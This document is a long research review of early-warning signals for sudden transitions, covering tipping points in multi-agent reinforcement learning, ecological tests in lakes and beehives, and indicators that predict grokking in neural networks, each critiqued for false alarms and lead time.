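### A shift driven by the value of the future

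Like exploration, the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, can tip a pair of learners. Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025) varied it in *Collective cooperative intelligence*. Two agents play a public-goods game, in which both do better if both contribute but each gains immediately by holding back. Each agent that holds back (defects) adds 10 percentage points to the probability that their shared environment collapses in that step. After a collapse, both agents lose 5 per step until the environment recovers, which has a 1% chance of happening in each step.

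Barfuss and colleagues solved averaged learning equations for this game from 250 random starting points at each discount factor. The agents always ended in full defection at discount factors below 0.7 and in full cooperation above 0.85. In between, both outcomes were stable, and the starting policies determined which one the agents reached. The average level of cooperation rose smoothly across this range because the basin of attraction of cooperation grew, even though each run ended in either full cooperation or full defection. Averaging over many runs can therefore make an abrupt change look gradual.

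The runs took longest to settle at discount factors around 0.75, roughly twice as long as at low values and ten times as long as at high ones. Barfuss and colleagues call this critical slowing down, but they measured how long agents took to settle from random starting policies, whereas the worked illustration concerns how quickly a settled pair recovers from a small push. Their peak also lies inside the range with two stable outcomes, not at its edges, where one outcome loses stability. The peak probably arises because many runs started near the boundary between the two basins and were delayed by the saddle point there. In one example, two runs with nearly identical starting policies seemed to have converged after about 180 steps. They stayed there for over 200 more steps, then moved to opposite outcomes.

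In another simulation, the discount factor changed slowly while the agents kept learning. They switched from defection to cooperation when it rose to about 0.83, but switched back only when it fell to 0.7. At 0.75, one pair of agents may therefore cooperate while another defects under the same conditions, depending on their history.

Barfuss and colleagues propose using early-warning indicators from other sciences to detect such transitions in collective learning, but they do not test any. Their equations contain no randomness, so there are no fluctuations whose variance or autocorrelation could rise. A test would have to add noise or run the original learning algorithms, and include control runs in which the discount factor stops short of the tipping point. This should be feasible because the code is public, in notebooks that accompany Barfuss (2024), *Supplementary Information for Collective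 Cooperative Intelligence*.

### Cooperation that is only a passing phase

The averaged equations have a weakness of their own. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, ran ordinary Q-learners on the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector got 5 and its partner got 0. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, so neither could punish the other. In one run, one agent started with a 90% probability of cooperating and the other with 70%, and they soon seemed to converge on full cooperation. This lasted for about two million steps before it collapsed, and the policies eventually settled into a permanent oscillation.

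Under the usual approximation, both agents in this game should instead settle within a few hundred steps at about 23% cooperation. Goll and colleagues trace the error to the assumption that an agent updates the values of all its actions at every step. A real Q-learner updates only the action it has just taken, so an agent that nearly always cooperates hardly ever learns what defection would earn. With the discount factor of 0.8 used in this run, the value of lasting mutual cooperation is 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. If the estimate for defection is still near zero, the agent (with T = 1) tries defection about once in three million steps.

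Goll and colleagues correct the equations by multiplying the learning speed for each action by the probability of taking it. The corrected model reproduces the long cooperative phase and shows that this phase is not an equilibrium. The model also has to track all four value estimates, because two pairs of agents with identical policies can have different estimates and go on to develop differently. This strengthens the case for recording value estimates as well as policies.

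(In the matching example, the correction makes little difference. Both actions are equally likely at m = 0, so all the rates are halved and the threshold remains at T = 0.5.)

The corrected model also has a tipping point. At T = 1, its equilibrium is stable up to a discount factor of about 0.75. Above that, agents that start with even slightly different policies begin to oscillate, each adapting too late to the other's last change. The equilibrium policies are the same on both sides of the threshold and only their stability changes, so calculating the equilibrium alone would not reveal the shift.

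Too little exploration can also support cooperation that would not otherwise last. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that choose at random a fraction ε of the time and otherwise take the action they rate highest. In the game, an agent can give its partner a benefit b at a cost c to itself. Defection always has the higher payoff, but agents that start with sufficiently optimistic estimates can get stuck in a mostly cooperative state if ε is below 1 − √(c/b), or 0.5 when the benefit is four times the cost. Geng and colleagues call this state a pseudo-equilibrium because it disappears with more exploration. An outcome measure alone would not distinguish it from cooperation that the agents have a reason to maintain.

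### Tipping in a parameter and change during training

Critical slowing down occurs when some condition changes slowly and an equilibrium loses its stability, but much of what happens in training doesn't fit this pattern.

If T is fixed at 0.45 from the start and both matching agents begin with a tilt of 0.001, the tilt grows by about 12% per unit of time. The matching rate takes about 45 units to reach 51%, by which time each agent is choosing its favoured action 57% of the time. If the initial tilt is ten times smaller, reaching 51% takes about 21 units longer. The agents started near a saddle point and moved away from it. No parameter changed and no equilibrium lost stability during the run, although on a plot of matches it looks like a sudden transition after a long period without progress. A test for increasingly slow recovery would find no trend before the rise, but an observer who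 could read the policies would see the tilt growing and could extrapolate it.

Chance can also move agents from one stable outcome to another while the parameters stay fixed. Geng and colleagues trained agents on a Stag Hunt, starting from defection, and varied the number of rounds in the batch used for each update. With smaller batches, the updates were noisier and the agents moved to cooperation sooner. In their theory, the rate of such switches falls exponentially with batch size. The equilibrium the agents leave is as stable just before the switch as it was long before, so there is no reason to expect a gradual loss of resilience.

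Even a real threshold in a parameter may give no warning if crossing it creates a new equilibrium without affecting the old one. Geng and colleagues let agents condition their choice on the previous round. They found that the Win-Stay, Lose-Shift strategy, which cooperates after rounds in which both agents did the same thing, becomes stable once the discount factor exceeds c/(b − c). With a benefit b of 3 and a cost c of 1, this threshold is 0.5. But universal defection remains stable above it, and a pair of defectors would show no slowing as the discount factor passed 0.5, even though cooperation had just become possible.

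Most training runs mix these cases because exploration falls on a schedule while the agents are still adjusting their estimates, as in many pricing experiments. A slower recovery late in training might therefore come from the approach to a critical point, a starting position near a saddle, or a lower learning rate.

Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2026), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents with simple value tables roughly followed the averaged equations when their learning rates were small, but agents with neural networks sometimes did not. To study the neural-network agents, Rudd-Jones and colleagues estimated stability directly from recorded training runs, using the Lyapunov exponent. This is the average rate at which two nearby learning paths move apart, and it is negative when they converge. In the matching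 example, it would rise from −0.5 at T = 1 to zero at T = 0.5, so it is a natural candidate for an alarm.

Rudd-Jones and colleagues estimated an exponent close to zero in four of their five environments, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they judged the agents to have reached a stable equilibrium. If the estimate is already near zero for a pair of agents that has settled, the method is too coarse to show an exponent approaching zero. They also discarded the early part of each run, where an onset would be most likely, because they were interested in long-run behaviour.

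An engineer could measure recovery more directly by saving copies of the agents during training, shifting both policies slightly in the same direction, and timing how long they take to move back as learning continues. This would require enough copies to average out the noise. If the shift grew instead of shrinking, the agents would already be past the critical point or leaving a saddle, regardless of their rewards.

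## How early-warning signals have performed in other sciences

Ecologists and climate scientists have spent about two decades looking for critical slowing down in real systems. They can rarely disturb an ecosystem and time its recovery, so they mostly rely on two indirect signs: variance rises as the effects of random disturbances pile up, and autocorrelation rises as successive measurements become more alike.

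Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) suggested in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* that the same warning signals may appear in a wide class of systems, from ecosystems to financial markets. Much of the later work rests on this claim. If it is right, one could use the signals without a detailed model of the system, and an observer of learning agents could watch for a tipping point without understanding the game or the algorithm. But *Early warning signals of infectious disease transitions* (2021), which reviews a literature mostly about ecosystems and the climate, notes that a signal typically works well for some systems and poorly for others.

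### Lakes and beehives

Some of the best evidence comes from lakes. Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues (2017, *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes*) added nutrients to whole lakes in six season-long trials to provoke cyanobacterial blooms. They tracked the standard deviation and autocorrelation of algal pigments and dissolved oxygen, and raised an alarm when these departed from the values in an untreated lake. Blooms followed in five of the six trials. At least one signal preceded the peak in all but one case, by 1 to 61 days.

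The untreated lake strengthens this design because weather that affects both lakes shouldn't set off the alarm. In *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*, Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues (2017) made a similar comparison using variation across a lake's surface, and found warning signals before a bloom in the enriched lake and no discernible change in the other. But only one of Wilkinson and colleagues' trials ended without a bloom, which is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. Counting a success whenever any of several signals responds also makes both hits and false alarms more likely.

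The results for honey bees were much worse. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) analysed ten hives, five of them infested with a parasitic mite. Four of the infested colonies collapsed, and the other six colonies survived. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes from August to November.

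Proverbio and colleagues scored each signal by its AUC, which measures how well it separates collapsing colonies from surviving ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Variance scored 0.32 with daily averages and 0.53 with the 20-minute readings, while autocorrelation scored 0.48 and 0.38. The best signal was a falling average temperature, which scored 0.57 and 0.66.

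Even this signal was useless as an alarm. With the 20-minute readings, it went off in all ten hives, including the six that survived. With daily averages, it caught only two of the four collapses and still flagged all six survivors. Proverbio and colleagues had picked the alarm threshold using these same hives, which should have made the signal look better than it would on new ones. One problem is that hives cool in autumn whether or not the colony is dying. Policy entropy has the same weakness when exploration decreases on a schedule.

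Proverbio and colleagues also simulated a colony whose foragers die at an increasing rate, and variance and autocorrelation rose as it approached collapse, as the theory predicts. But the trend became statistically significant only with about 1,600 days of data at each of ten death rates, and a year at each was not enough. In the model, a colony takes roughly 13 to 18 days to recover from a small disturbance, so a year contains only 20 to 30 recovery times. Detecting the trend in real hives is harder still, because temperature is a poor proxy for the number of bees and its random fluctuations are strongly autocorrelated.

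### Why a signal can be missing

A system near a tipping point usually becomes unstable in only one direction. In the matching game, for example, an observer who tracked only the difference between the two agents would have seen recovery speed up as exploration fell, rather than the slowdown that serves as a warning.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, analyze what happens when a measurement mixes the unstable direction with stable ones. In their model, the variance in the unstable direction grows in inverse proportion to the square root of the remaining distance to the tipping point. Suppose this variance starts at 1, the stable directions add a constant 10, and an alarm goes off when the measured variance has risen by 50%. If the unstable direction were measured alone, the alarm would go off with 44% of the initial distance left. In the mixture,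 the total variance has to rise from 11 to 16.5, which happens only when 2.4% of the distance is left. An observer who mistook the mixture for the unstable direction would conclude at this point that 44% remained.

The absence of a signal is therefore weak evidence of safety. This matters especially for neural networks, whose policies cover a huge number of situations. If two agents begin to coordinate in only a few situations, a signal averaged over all of them is a mixture of this kind.

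Random disturbances can also push a system into another state before it reaches the tipping point. The average wait for such a jump shortens as the system approaches that point, but measuring a rise in variance takes time, a problem Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen call a "race against the clock". In their earlier study of Atlantic Ocean currents, *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023), a rise in variance becomes detectable with a 50-year window of data only partway to the tipping point. At that stage, detecting a rise in autocorrelation would take about 75 years of data. Closer to the tipping point, the average wait for a chance jump is shorter than the 50-year window.

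If conditions stay constant and a system jumps purely by chance, there is no loss of stability to detect. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, add that a system can tip without slowing down when conditions change faster than it can adjust. In some models, recovery even speeds up before the transition, so variance and autocorrelation fall.

### Rising variance without a tipping point

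It is just as easy to make the opposite error and see a warning where there is no tipping point. Researchers often summarise a warning signal with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the signal rises at every step and around 0 if it has no trend. Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, simulated a process with no tipping point in which the random fluctuations grew at a steady rate. The variance of this process had an average τ of 0.87, compared with 0.78 for a system that was approaching a tipping point.

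Masuda's solution is to test the shape of the rise in variance. Near many tipping points, variance rises increasingly fast along a particular curve, so the method raises an alarm only when such a curve fits clearly better than a straight line at three consecutive steps. It detected the approaching tipping point in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on the system, and raised no false alarms in 100 runs of each of two systems without a tipping point. It was much less reliable at predicting where the tipping point lay.

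This method is promising for training runs, but its false-alarm tests were fairly easy. Exploration often falls exponentially rather than linearly, which could bend the variance curve even without a tipping point. Masuda did not test noise that accelerates for reasons like this, or try the method on real data.

### Watching only some of the units

Kato and Masuda's study of synchronizing oscillators is the closest analogue to agents starting to coordinate. They used Masuda's shape test while observing only three to five units of each group, and tried two signals, the variance of each unit's position and the average synchrony among the observed units. The table gives the share of runs in which each signal raised an alarm before the whole group synchronized.

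| Choice of observed units | Variance of each unit's position | Average synchrony among observed units |
|---|---|---|
| By behaviour at 90% of critical coupling | 100% | 90% |
| By behaviour at 50% of critical coupling | 88% | 56% |
| Most connections | 91% | 76% |
| Random | 82% | 38% |
| Fewest connections | 35% | 9% |

Choosing well-connected units worked nearly as well as choosing by behaviour, and required only a map of which units influence which. Doubling the number of observed units raised the detection rates for random choices to 94% and 61%. The variance of synchrony remained a poor signal, detecting at most 35% of transitions even with twice as many units. A few oscillators often line up by chance, which probably hides any increase in this variance.

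Part of the lead may come from how Kato and Masuda defined onset, which they placed at the point where the group's synchrony had risen 20% of the way from its starting level to complete synchrony. Synchrony among a few units can rise visibly before then, which makes it more a sensitive measure of the outcome than a leading signal. However, the ranking of the signals stayed the same when they moved the threshold to 10% or 30%.

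Covariance between units seems a natural signal of coordination, but adding it to a signal based on variance can weaken the warning. In *Using covariance of node states to design early warning signals*, Yu, MacLaren and Masuda (2025) scored each signal by how much it changed between a point far from the tipping point and one close to it, relative to its sampling error. In a chain of four units where the outer two received very little noise, the variances of the outer two scored 7.77, and adding the covariance between them reduced the score to 6.84. When the outer units instead received five times as much noise as the inner ones, the best signal used only the inner two.

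In larger simulated networks, too, the variances of single units gave better warnings than covariances, so it may be better to monitor a few well-chosen agents than every pair. But the variance of single agents can at best signal that some change is near. An observer would still need measures of dependence to judge whether that change will be coordination.

### Studying only the runs that tipped

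Researchers often test warning signals on historical collapses, because those are the cases they know about. Boettiger and Hastings show how this can mislead in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012). They simulated animal populations that die out if they fall below a certain size. Conditions stayed constant, so no tipping point was approaching, but 266 populations died out by chance. In the period just before these collapses, variance and autocorrelation were more likely to show a rising trend than in the simulations as a whole.

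A population above the threshold tends to return to its normal size, so crossing the threshold takes a rapid series of losses, which raises both the variance and the autocorrelation. The collapse that follows doesn't make the alarm a successful warning because, as Boettiger and Hastings point out, the population was still unlikely to collapse at the moment of the alarm. Other populations could have had a similar series of losses and recovered, but a study of collapses alone would leave them out.

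Collecting training runs that ended in coordination and looking back from the moment of change would be the same mistake. This applies, for example, to the agents that switched to hunting stags because of noisy updates. Repeating the experiment and analysing every run, whether or not it tipped, solves the problem. Cutting off the end of the record would not solve it, because nobody knows exactly where the final excursion began.

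### Base rates

Even an honestly tested detector can give mostly false alarms if coordination is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 training runs will end in coordination, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the others. It catches 18 runs that end in coordination and falsely flags 98 that don't, so only 18 of its 116 alarms, or about 16%, are correct. If half of the runs ended in coordination, 90% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

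A 10% false-alarm rate per run is also hard to achieve, because an alarm that operates throughout training can misfire at any check. With 100 independent checks per run, the false-alarm rate per check would have to be about 0.1%. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings recommend plotting the full trade-off between missed events and false alarms for the data at hand. They found that reliable detection from summary statistics can be difficult even in a best-case scenario.

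An alarm that is usually wrong may still be useful. In the example, an engineer would have to examine 116 runs instead of 1,000 and would miss only two cases of coordination. This would be worthwhile if the follow-up were easy, such as freezing the agents and swapping their partners, but not if every alarm meant abandoning an expensive run.

### What carries over to training runs

Training runs have some large advantages over lakes and hives, because an experimenter can repeat them hundreds of times, including under conditions where coordination never occurs. Runs without coordination help avoid the selection error and allow a proper estimate of the false-alarm rate.

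Software can also record every update, though this helps less than one might expect. In the bee simulations, a signal took about four years to emerge at every sampling interval shorter than 100 days, because measurements taken within one recovery time carry much the same information. Starting many copies from the same saved point with different random numbers helps more. If the copies run long enough to separate, 500 of them give 500 nearly independent measurements of the agents' stability at one stage of training. An engineer can also disturb every copy and time its recovery, whereas ecologists don't have hundreds of identical lakes to test this way.

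The main obstacle to using these signals on learning agents is that many training runs lower the learning rate and exploration over time. The theory assumes that the system's stability changes while its response to noise stays the same. For example, suppose an agent updates its estimate of one action's value from random rewards with a constant average. If the learning rate falls from 0.1 to 0.01 while the game and the other agents stay the same, the autocorrelation between successive estimates rises from 0.9 to 0.99, as if a tipping point were near, but the variance of the estimates falls by about 90%, as if the tipping point were moving away.

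Falling exploration is harder to correct for, because it can move the agents towards a real tipping point while also changing how often they update each estimate. Control runs with the same schedule would help if they don't end in coordination. An engineer could also copy the agents at several stages of training, hold each copy's learning rate and exploration fixed, let it settle, and measure its recovery. This comes closer to the slowly changing conditions that the theory assumes, but the copies may settle into behaviour that the original run never reaches because its learning rate and exploration keep changing.

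## Single-network training: grokking and hidden progress

Early signals are easier to look for in a single network than in a group of agents, because the task never changes and the experimenter knows every right answer. The best-studied case is grokking, in which a network suddenly succeeds on unseen data long after it has fitted its training data. Grokking suggests that an abrupt improvement can have a gradual cause inside the network, which an observer might detect before the improvement appears.

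The standard task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, usually one with a prime number of hours. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used 113 hours, which gives 12,769 possible sums. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 30% of the sums and tested it on the rest. The network soon memorised every training sum but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

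During the long wait before a network generalises, the usual measures don't show that the change is coming. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, points out that a network with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy might generalise soon or never.

### Arithmetic on a circle

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the finished network's weights how it added. It places each number on a circle, at the angle 2πka/113 for the number a, where k sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle. Adding the angles for a and b gives the angle for their sum, and complete turns drop out, as they do on a clock. The network then scores each possible answer c by

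cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. For any single k, some wrong answer scores 0.998, so the network adds up the scores for five values of k, its key frequencies. Only the right answer scores 1 on all five.

To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed all but the key frequencies from the network's output. The loss, a measure of error, fell by 70%. Removing any one key frequency instead raised the loss sharply.

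They then built two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before performance changes abruptly. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the key frequencies are kept in its output, so it falls as the circular method improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when the key frequencies are removed, and it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

For the first 1,400 epochs, the network only memorised. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Test loss dropped suddenly only after epoch 9,400, as weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training, removed the memorised answers.

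This is a leading signal in the strict sense. Testing the network on every unseen sum at epoch 9,000 would still have given poor results, because the memorised solution was masking the new one. But nobody could have calculated either measure at that point, because Nanda and colleagues took the five key frequencies from the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such research, describes this as the typical procedure, with researchers analysing the completed mechanism before going back to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot predict when the change will happen. Their work is good evidence that hidden progress exists, but it doesn't provide a way to warn of the change during training.

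### Forecasts from the loss and from groups of neurons

An alarm has to use a signal available during the run. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used the training loss. They trained transformers on addition modulo 97 with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. For each combination, they measured how strongly the loss oscillated during the first 400 steps by filtering out its slow trend and taking the variance of the rest. They compared the variance with accuracy on unseen sums after 10,000 steps.

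The two maps looked similar, so the early oscillations gave some indication of which networks would generalise. In one example the network took about 7,000 steps to generalise, which would make this a very early forecast. But it predicts only whether a network will generalise, not when, and Notsawo and colleagues present the match as a pair of maps, without hit and false-alarm rates. The learning rate and weight decay also affect both the oscillations and the final accuracy, so an engineer who knows these settings may learn little more from the oscillations.

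Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, looked for cooperation between neurons. Their measure, called O-information, is

Ω = (n − 2) H(Z) + Σ [ H(Zⱼ) − H(all except Zⱼ) ],

where H is entropy, Z is the whole group of n variables and the sum runs over its members. If three variables are copies of one coin toss, Ω is +1 bit, which indicates redundancy. If two are independent tosses and the third records whether they match, Ω is −1 bit. This indicates synergy, because no single variable reveals anything about another, but any two determine the third.

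Clauw and colleagues sorted 250 neurons into ten clusters and searched for the combination of clusters with the most synergy. Synergy peaked early in networks with a weight decay of 0.1 or 2, which grokked. It was lower in networks with a weight decay of 10 or 50, which never grokked. This comparison has the same weakness as the one based on oscillations, because the groups differed in their settings. With a weight decay of 0.1, synergy also rose, fell and rose again before the network generalised, so the first peak did not mark when generalisation happened. Each setting had only five runs, and Clauw and colleagues call the work preliminary.

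O-information would be easy to calculate for agents' actions instead of neurons, and it could reveal dependence among a group of agents that doesn't appear in any pair. But it is always zero for two variables, so an observer of the two sellers would have to add a third, such as last period's price.

### Spectral entropy

More ambitiously, *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a signal that engineers can calculate during training, an alarm threshold, and a formula for the time remaining.

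Just before its final layer, their transformer represents each sum as a list of 128 numbers, or a point in a space with 128 dimensions. Truong and colleagues take the points for 512 training sums and calculate the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ₁₂₈ of their covariance matrix. These are the variances of the points along 128 perpendicular directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by their total gives the shares pₖ, and the normalised spectral entropy is

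H̃ = −Σ pₖ log pₖ / log 128.

The entropy is 1 if the points spread equally in all directions and 0 if they lie on a line. (Policy entropy applies the same sum to action probabilities.) Training began at an entropy of roughly 0.78, which corresponds to an even spread over about 44 directions. The proposed threshold of 0.609 corresponds to an even spread over about 19.

Truong and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starting weights on a fifth of the sums modulo 97. The networks memorised these sums within about 500 steps but took 14,360 steps on average to reach 99% test accuracy, which Truong and colleagues define as the onset of grokking. They report that entropy fell below 0.609 before onset in every run, on average 1,020 steps earlier.

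To test whether the fall in entropy matters, they blended each representation with 10% of another during training, which was meant to keep the points spread out. This delayed grokking by a reported 5,020 steps (the averages in their table differ by 5,060). When they also rescaled the weights to match the overall size in the normal runs, the delay was 8,304 steps among the 28 of 30 networks that grokked, so weight size is unlikely to explain the delay.

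However, the blending also made the task harder, because the network had to answer correctly from both blended and clean representations. That could cause a delay even if entropy played no part, and Truong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rule out such side effects. They also say the blending kept entropy above the threshold, yet all ten networks in the basic version of the experiment eventually grokked. If entropy did stay above the threshold, a network can generalise without crossing it.

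### Does entropy fall before accuracy rises?

The threshold of 0.609 is the average entropy at the step where test accuracy reaches 99%. That step comes at the end of the rise in accuracy, so there is no reason to expect every run to cross the threshold earlier. Entropy at that step ranged from 0.584 to 0.654 in the ten runs, so at least one network had generalised while still above the threshold. The same was true of three of the five networks in a separate set of runs.

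The lead of 1,020 steps is also measured from the threshold crossing in one place and, in another, from the point when entropy has fallen by more than 0.05 within five checks (1,000 steps). That is about four times the average rate of decline before onset, so the drop could be part of the transition rather than a warning of it.

Truong and colleagues don't report test accuracy at the time of the alarm, which would show whether it had already begun to rise. In Nanda and colleagues' network, test loss fell over 4,600 epochs. The settings were different, but if accuracy in the newer experiment took even 2,000 steps to rise from near zero to 99%, an alarm 1,020 steps before it reached 99% would have come after the rise began. An ordinary alarm set at 5% test accuracy might then have gone off earlier.

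The threshold also varies with the task. It was 0.605 for addition in a further set of runs, 0.589 for both multiplication and subtraction, and 0.655 for combining permutations of five objects. In the permutation task, the sharp drop in entropy preceded onset in only five of ten runs. Truong and colleagues recommend completing three to five runs of any new task to find its threshold, so the alarm cannot be used on a task that nobody has yet seen a network learn.

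Low entropy can also occur without grokking. In a multilayer perceptron, a simpler type of network, entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15 while test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. All ten transformers in the main experiment grokked, so a false-alarm rate cannot be estimated from them.

The forecast of the remaining time is

ΔT = 245,000 × (H̃ − 0.609)^1.65.

At an entropy of 0.70, for example, the formula gives about 4,700 remaining steps. Its R² is 0.543, so it explains about half the variation in the remaining time, and Truong and colleagues put its 95% margin of error at roughly 6,000 steps either way. A network at 0.70 might therefore be anywhere from already generalising to more than 10,000 steps short of doing so. The formula did better than others based on weights or training accuracy, but the comparison omits the most obvious alternative, the number of steps already completed.

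The average error of 4.1% is less impressive than it sounds, because it applies to the forecast of total training time made just before onset. By then nearly all of that time has passed, and simply predicting that the network will grok at the next check would have almost no error.

Truong and colleagues also make a careless reporting error. They give the correlation between entropy and the size of the weights as −0.248, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.049 to 0.050, which excludes the estimate itself. That is almost exactly the interval expected around a correlation of zero with their 1,556 data points, so they probably reported the wrong range. The usual formula would give about −0.29 to −0.20, though even this treats repeated measurements of ten runs as independent. The mistake does not affect the lead time, but it is a reason to replicate the study.

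The power law also does not show that the network is near a critical point. Truong and colleagues compare it to critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from disturbances, but the formula implies only that entropy falls faster as onset approaches. The learning rate and weight decay were constant, so no changing condition was pushing the network towards a tipping point. In this respect, grokking is more like the matching agents that slowly left a saddle point at a fixed level of exploration. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) also warns that a delay followed by a sharp change does not establish any particular kind of phase transition.

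### Signals tested against runs that never grok

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, used a more direct measure of how well a network organises its representations. It groups problems by their answer, then divides the average squared distance between groups by the average squared spread within each group. The alarm goes off when this ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. In eight runs on multiplication, the alarm always came before the network reached 95% test accuracy, by 950 steps on average. An alarm based on the size of the weights came 450 steps too late. A gradient-based alarm was about 2,000 steps early in some runs and 6,000 late in others.

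The consistency is impressive, but all eight runs grokked. Calculating the ratio also requires the correct answers to unseen sums, so anyone who can calculate it can measure test accuracy and set a more sensitive threshold than 95%.

In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) included runs that never grokked. They recorded the probability that a transformer gave to the correct answer for each of 100 training sums, and summarised the logarithms of these probabilities with 19 quantiles. In each short window of training, they fitted a linear rule for how the quantiles changed from step to step. The residual, the part of the change that the rule cannot reproduce, should increase when the network reorganises. Their alarm goes off when the residual exceeds ten times the run's own baseline in two consecutive windows.

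They fixed this rule in advance and tested it on 17 new runs. It flagged four of the five that grokked, a median of 1,068 steps before they reached 99% accuracy (95% interval 142 to 2,426), but also six of the 12 that did not. Six of its ten alarms were false, and that share would be higher if grokking were rarer. A lower threshold flagged all five runs that grokked but also 11 of the 12 that did not, while a higher one flagged two that grokked and three that did not. On a different set of random seeds, the original rule produced almost no alarms and detected no grokking.

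| Signal | Runs that grokked | Onset (test accuracy) | Reported lead | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral entropy (Truong and colleagues) | 10 of 10 | 99% | 1,020 steps (mean) | No control runs in the main test |
| Distance ratio (Golwala) | 8 of 8 | 95% | 950 steps (mean) | No control runs |
| Residual (Wang and colleagues) | 5 of 17 | 99% | 1,068 steps (median) | 6 of 12 |

Wang and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.93, which would be near-perfect separation. That figure cannot describe the alarms, because a rule that catches two runs in five at a false-alarm rate of 25% has an AUC of at most 0.85, however well it does at other thresholds. In another comparison, scoring each run by its highest residual gave an AUC of 0.41, which is worse than guessing, while scoring runs by the size of their weights gave 0.98.

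The residual is more useful for finding fragile periods within a run. Wang and colleagues added the same small amount of noise to the weights at different times, and the noise changed the network's behaviour about three times as much when the residual was high. But halving the learning rate when the alarm went off gave no reliable speedup, and one run in ten failed. They present the residual as a way to locate the transition, "not a universal early-warning predictor or an intervention rule." That seems right to me, and the spectral-entropy results would support a similar claim better than the one Truong and colleagues make.

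### Representation and readout

*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect some advance warning from internal signals. It splits a network into an encoder, which turns inputs into representations, and a readout, the final layer, which turns representations into answers. In several tasks, the encoder improved gradually from early in training, while the readout adapted faster and fitted the training examples. The network generalised once the representations were good enough and the readout had lost its bias.

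To measure the encoder's progress, they projected its representations onto fewer and fewer random dimensions and found the smallest number at which a linear boundary could still separate the answers. On unseen data, roughly 5% to 50% of the total improvement came before grokking began, depending on the task and type of network. There is therefore some early progress to detect, though sometimes not much, and because the improvement is gradual, there is no obvious point at which to raise an alarm.

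A late jump in accuracy is not always a sign of hidden progress. Chou and colleagues re-examined a well-known example of grokking in a network trained to recognise handwritten digits. The original experiment multiplied the initial weights by more than four and used only 1,000 of the 60,000 images. The network's representations got worse before its accuracy rose, and the delay disappeared with standard training. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues more broadly that grokking outside algorithmic tasks has mostly depended on inflated initial weights. However, *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence of grokking in large-scale language-model training, where different abilities emerge at different times.

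### From one network to several agents

In these experiments the right answer never changes, and researchers can use unseen examples to test at any time whether the network has learned it. When two sellers are learning, however, the best price for each shifts as its rival learns, and there is no answer key for testing whether they can coordinate in situations they have not yet met.

As of December 2026, no study appears to have directly examined grokking among agents that learn together. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) uses the word for a sudden improvement, after a long period of little success, in language models that learn programming and simulation tasks by trial and error. But the improvement is in the training score rather than on unseen data, and each model learns alone.

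Communication games would be a good place to start looking for grokking in coordination. One agent sees an object and sends a message, and the other has to identify the object. Experimenters can hold some objects back as a test. *Emergent Communication* (2022) found that agents trained on small sets of objects had trouble with new ones, which is the first half of grokking. A follow-up could keep training such pairs to see whether success on new objects arrives late and suddenly, and whether any signal changes beforehand. But different pairs may invent different codes, so a progress measure built from one pair's finished code might not work for another.

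The most useful idea to carry over is testing for abilities the agents have but do not yet use. An engineer could freeze a copy of one seller's network and train a new readout to predict the rival's next price from its representations. If this readout predicted better than one trained on an untrained network, the seller would have learned something about its rival, perhaps before acting on it. The engineer could also change the rival's last price in the network's input and check whether the value estimates change while the chosen price stays the same. Both tests would need control runs that end in competition, because a seller that learns to undercut its rival also has to learn how the rival behaves.

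Spectral entropy is harder to apply to pricing programs. Those that use value tables have no internal representation to measure. In a neural network, a fall in spectral entropy would show only that the representations had become more concentrated, which, like a fall in policy entropy, could happen just as readily when agents learn to compete. The threshold would also have to be set using completed runs in the same market.

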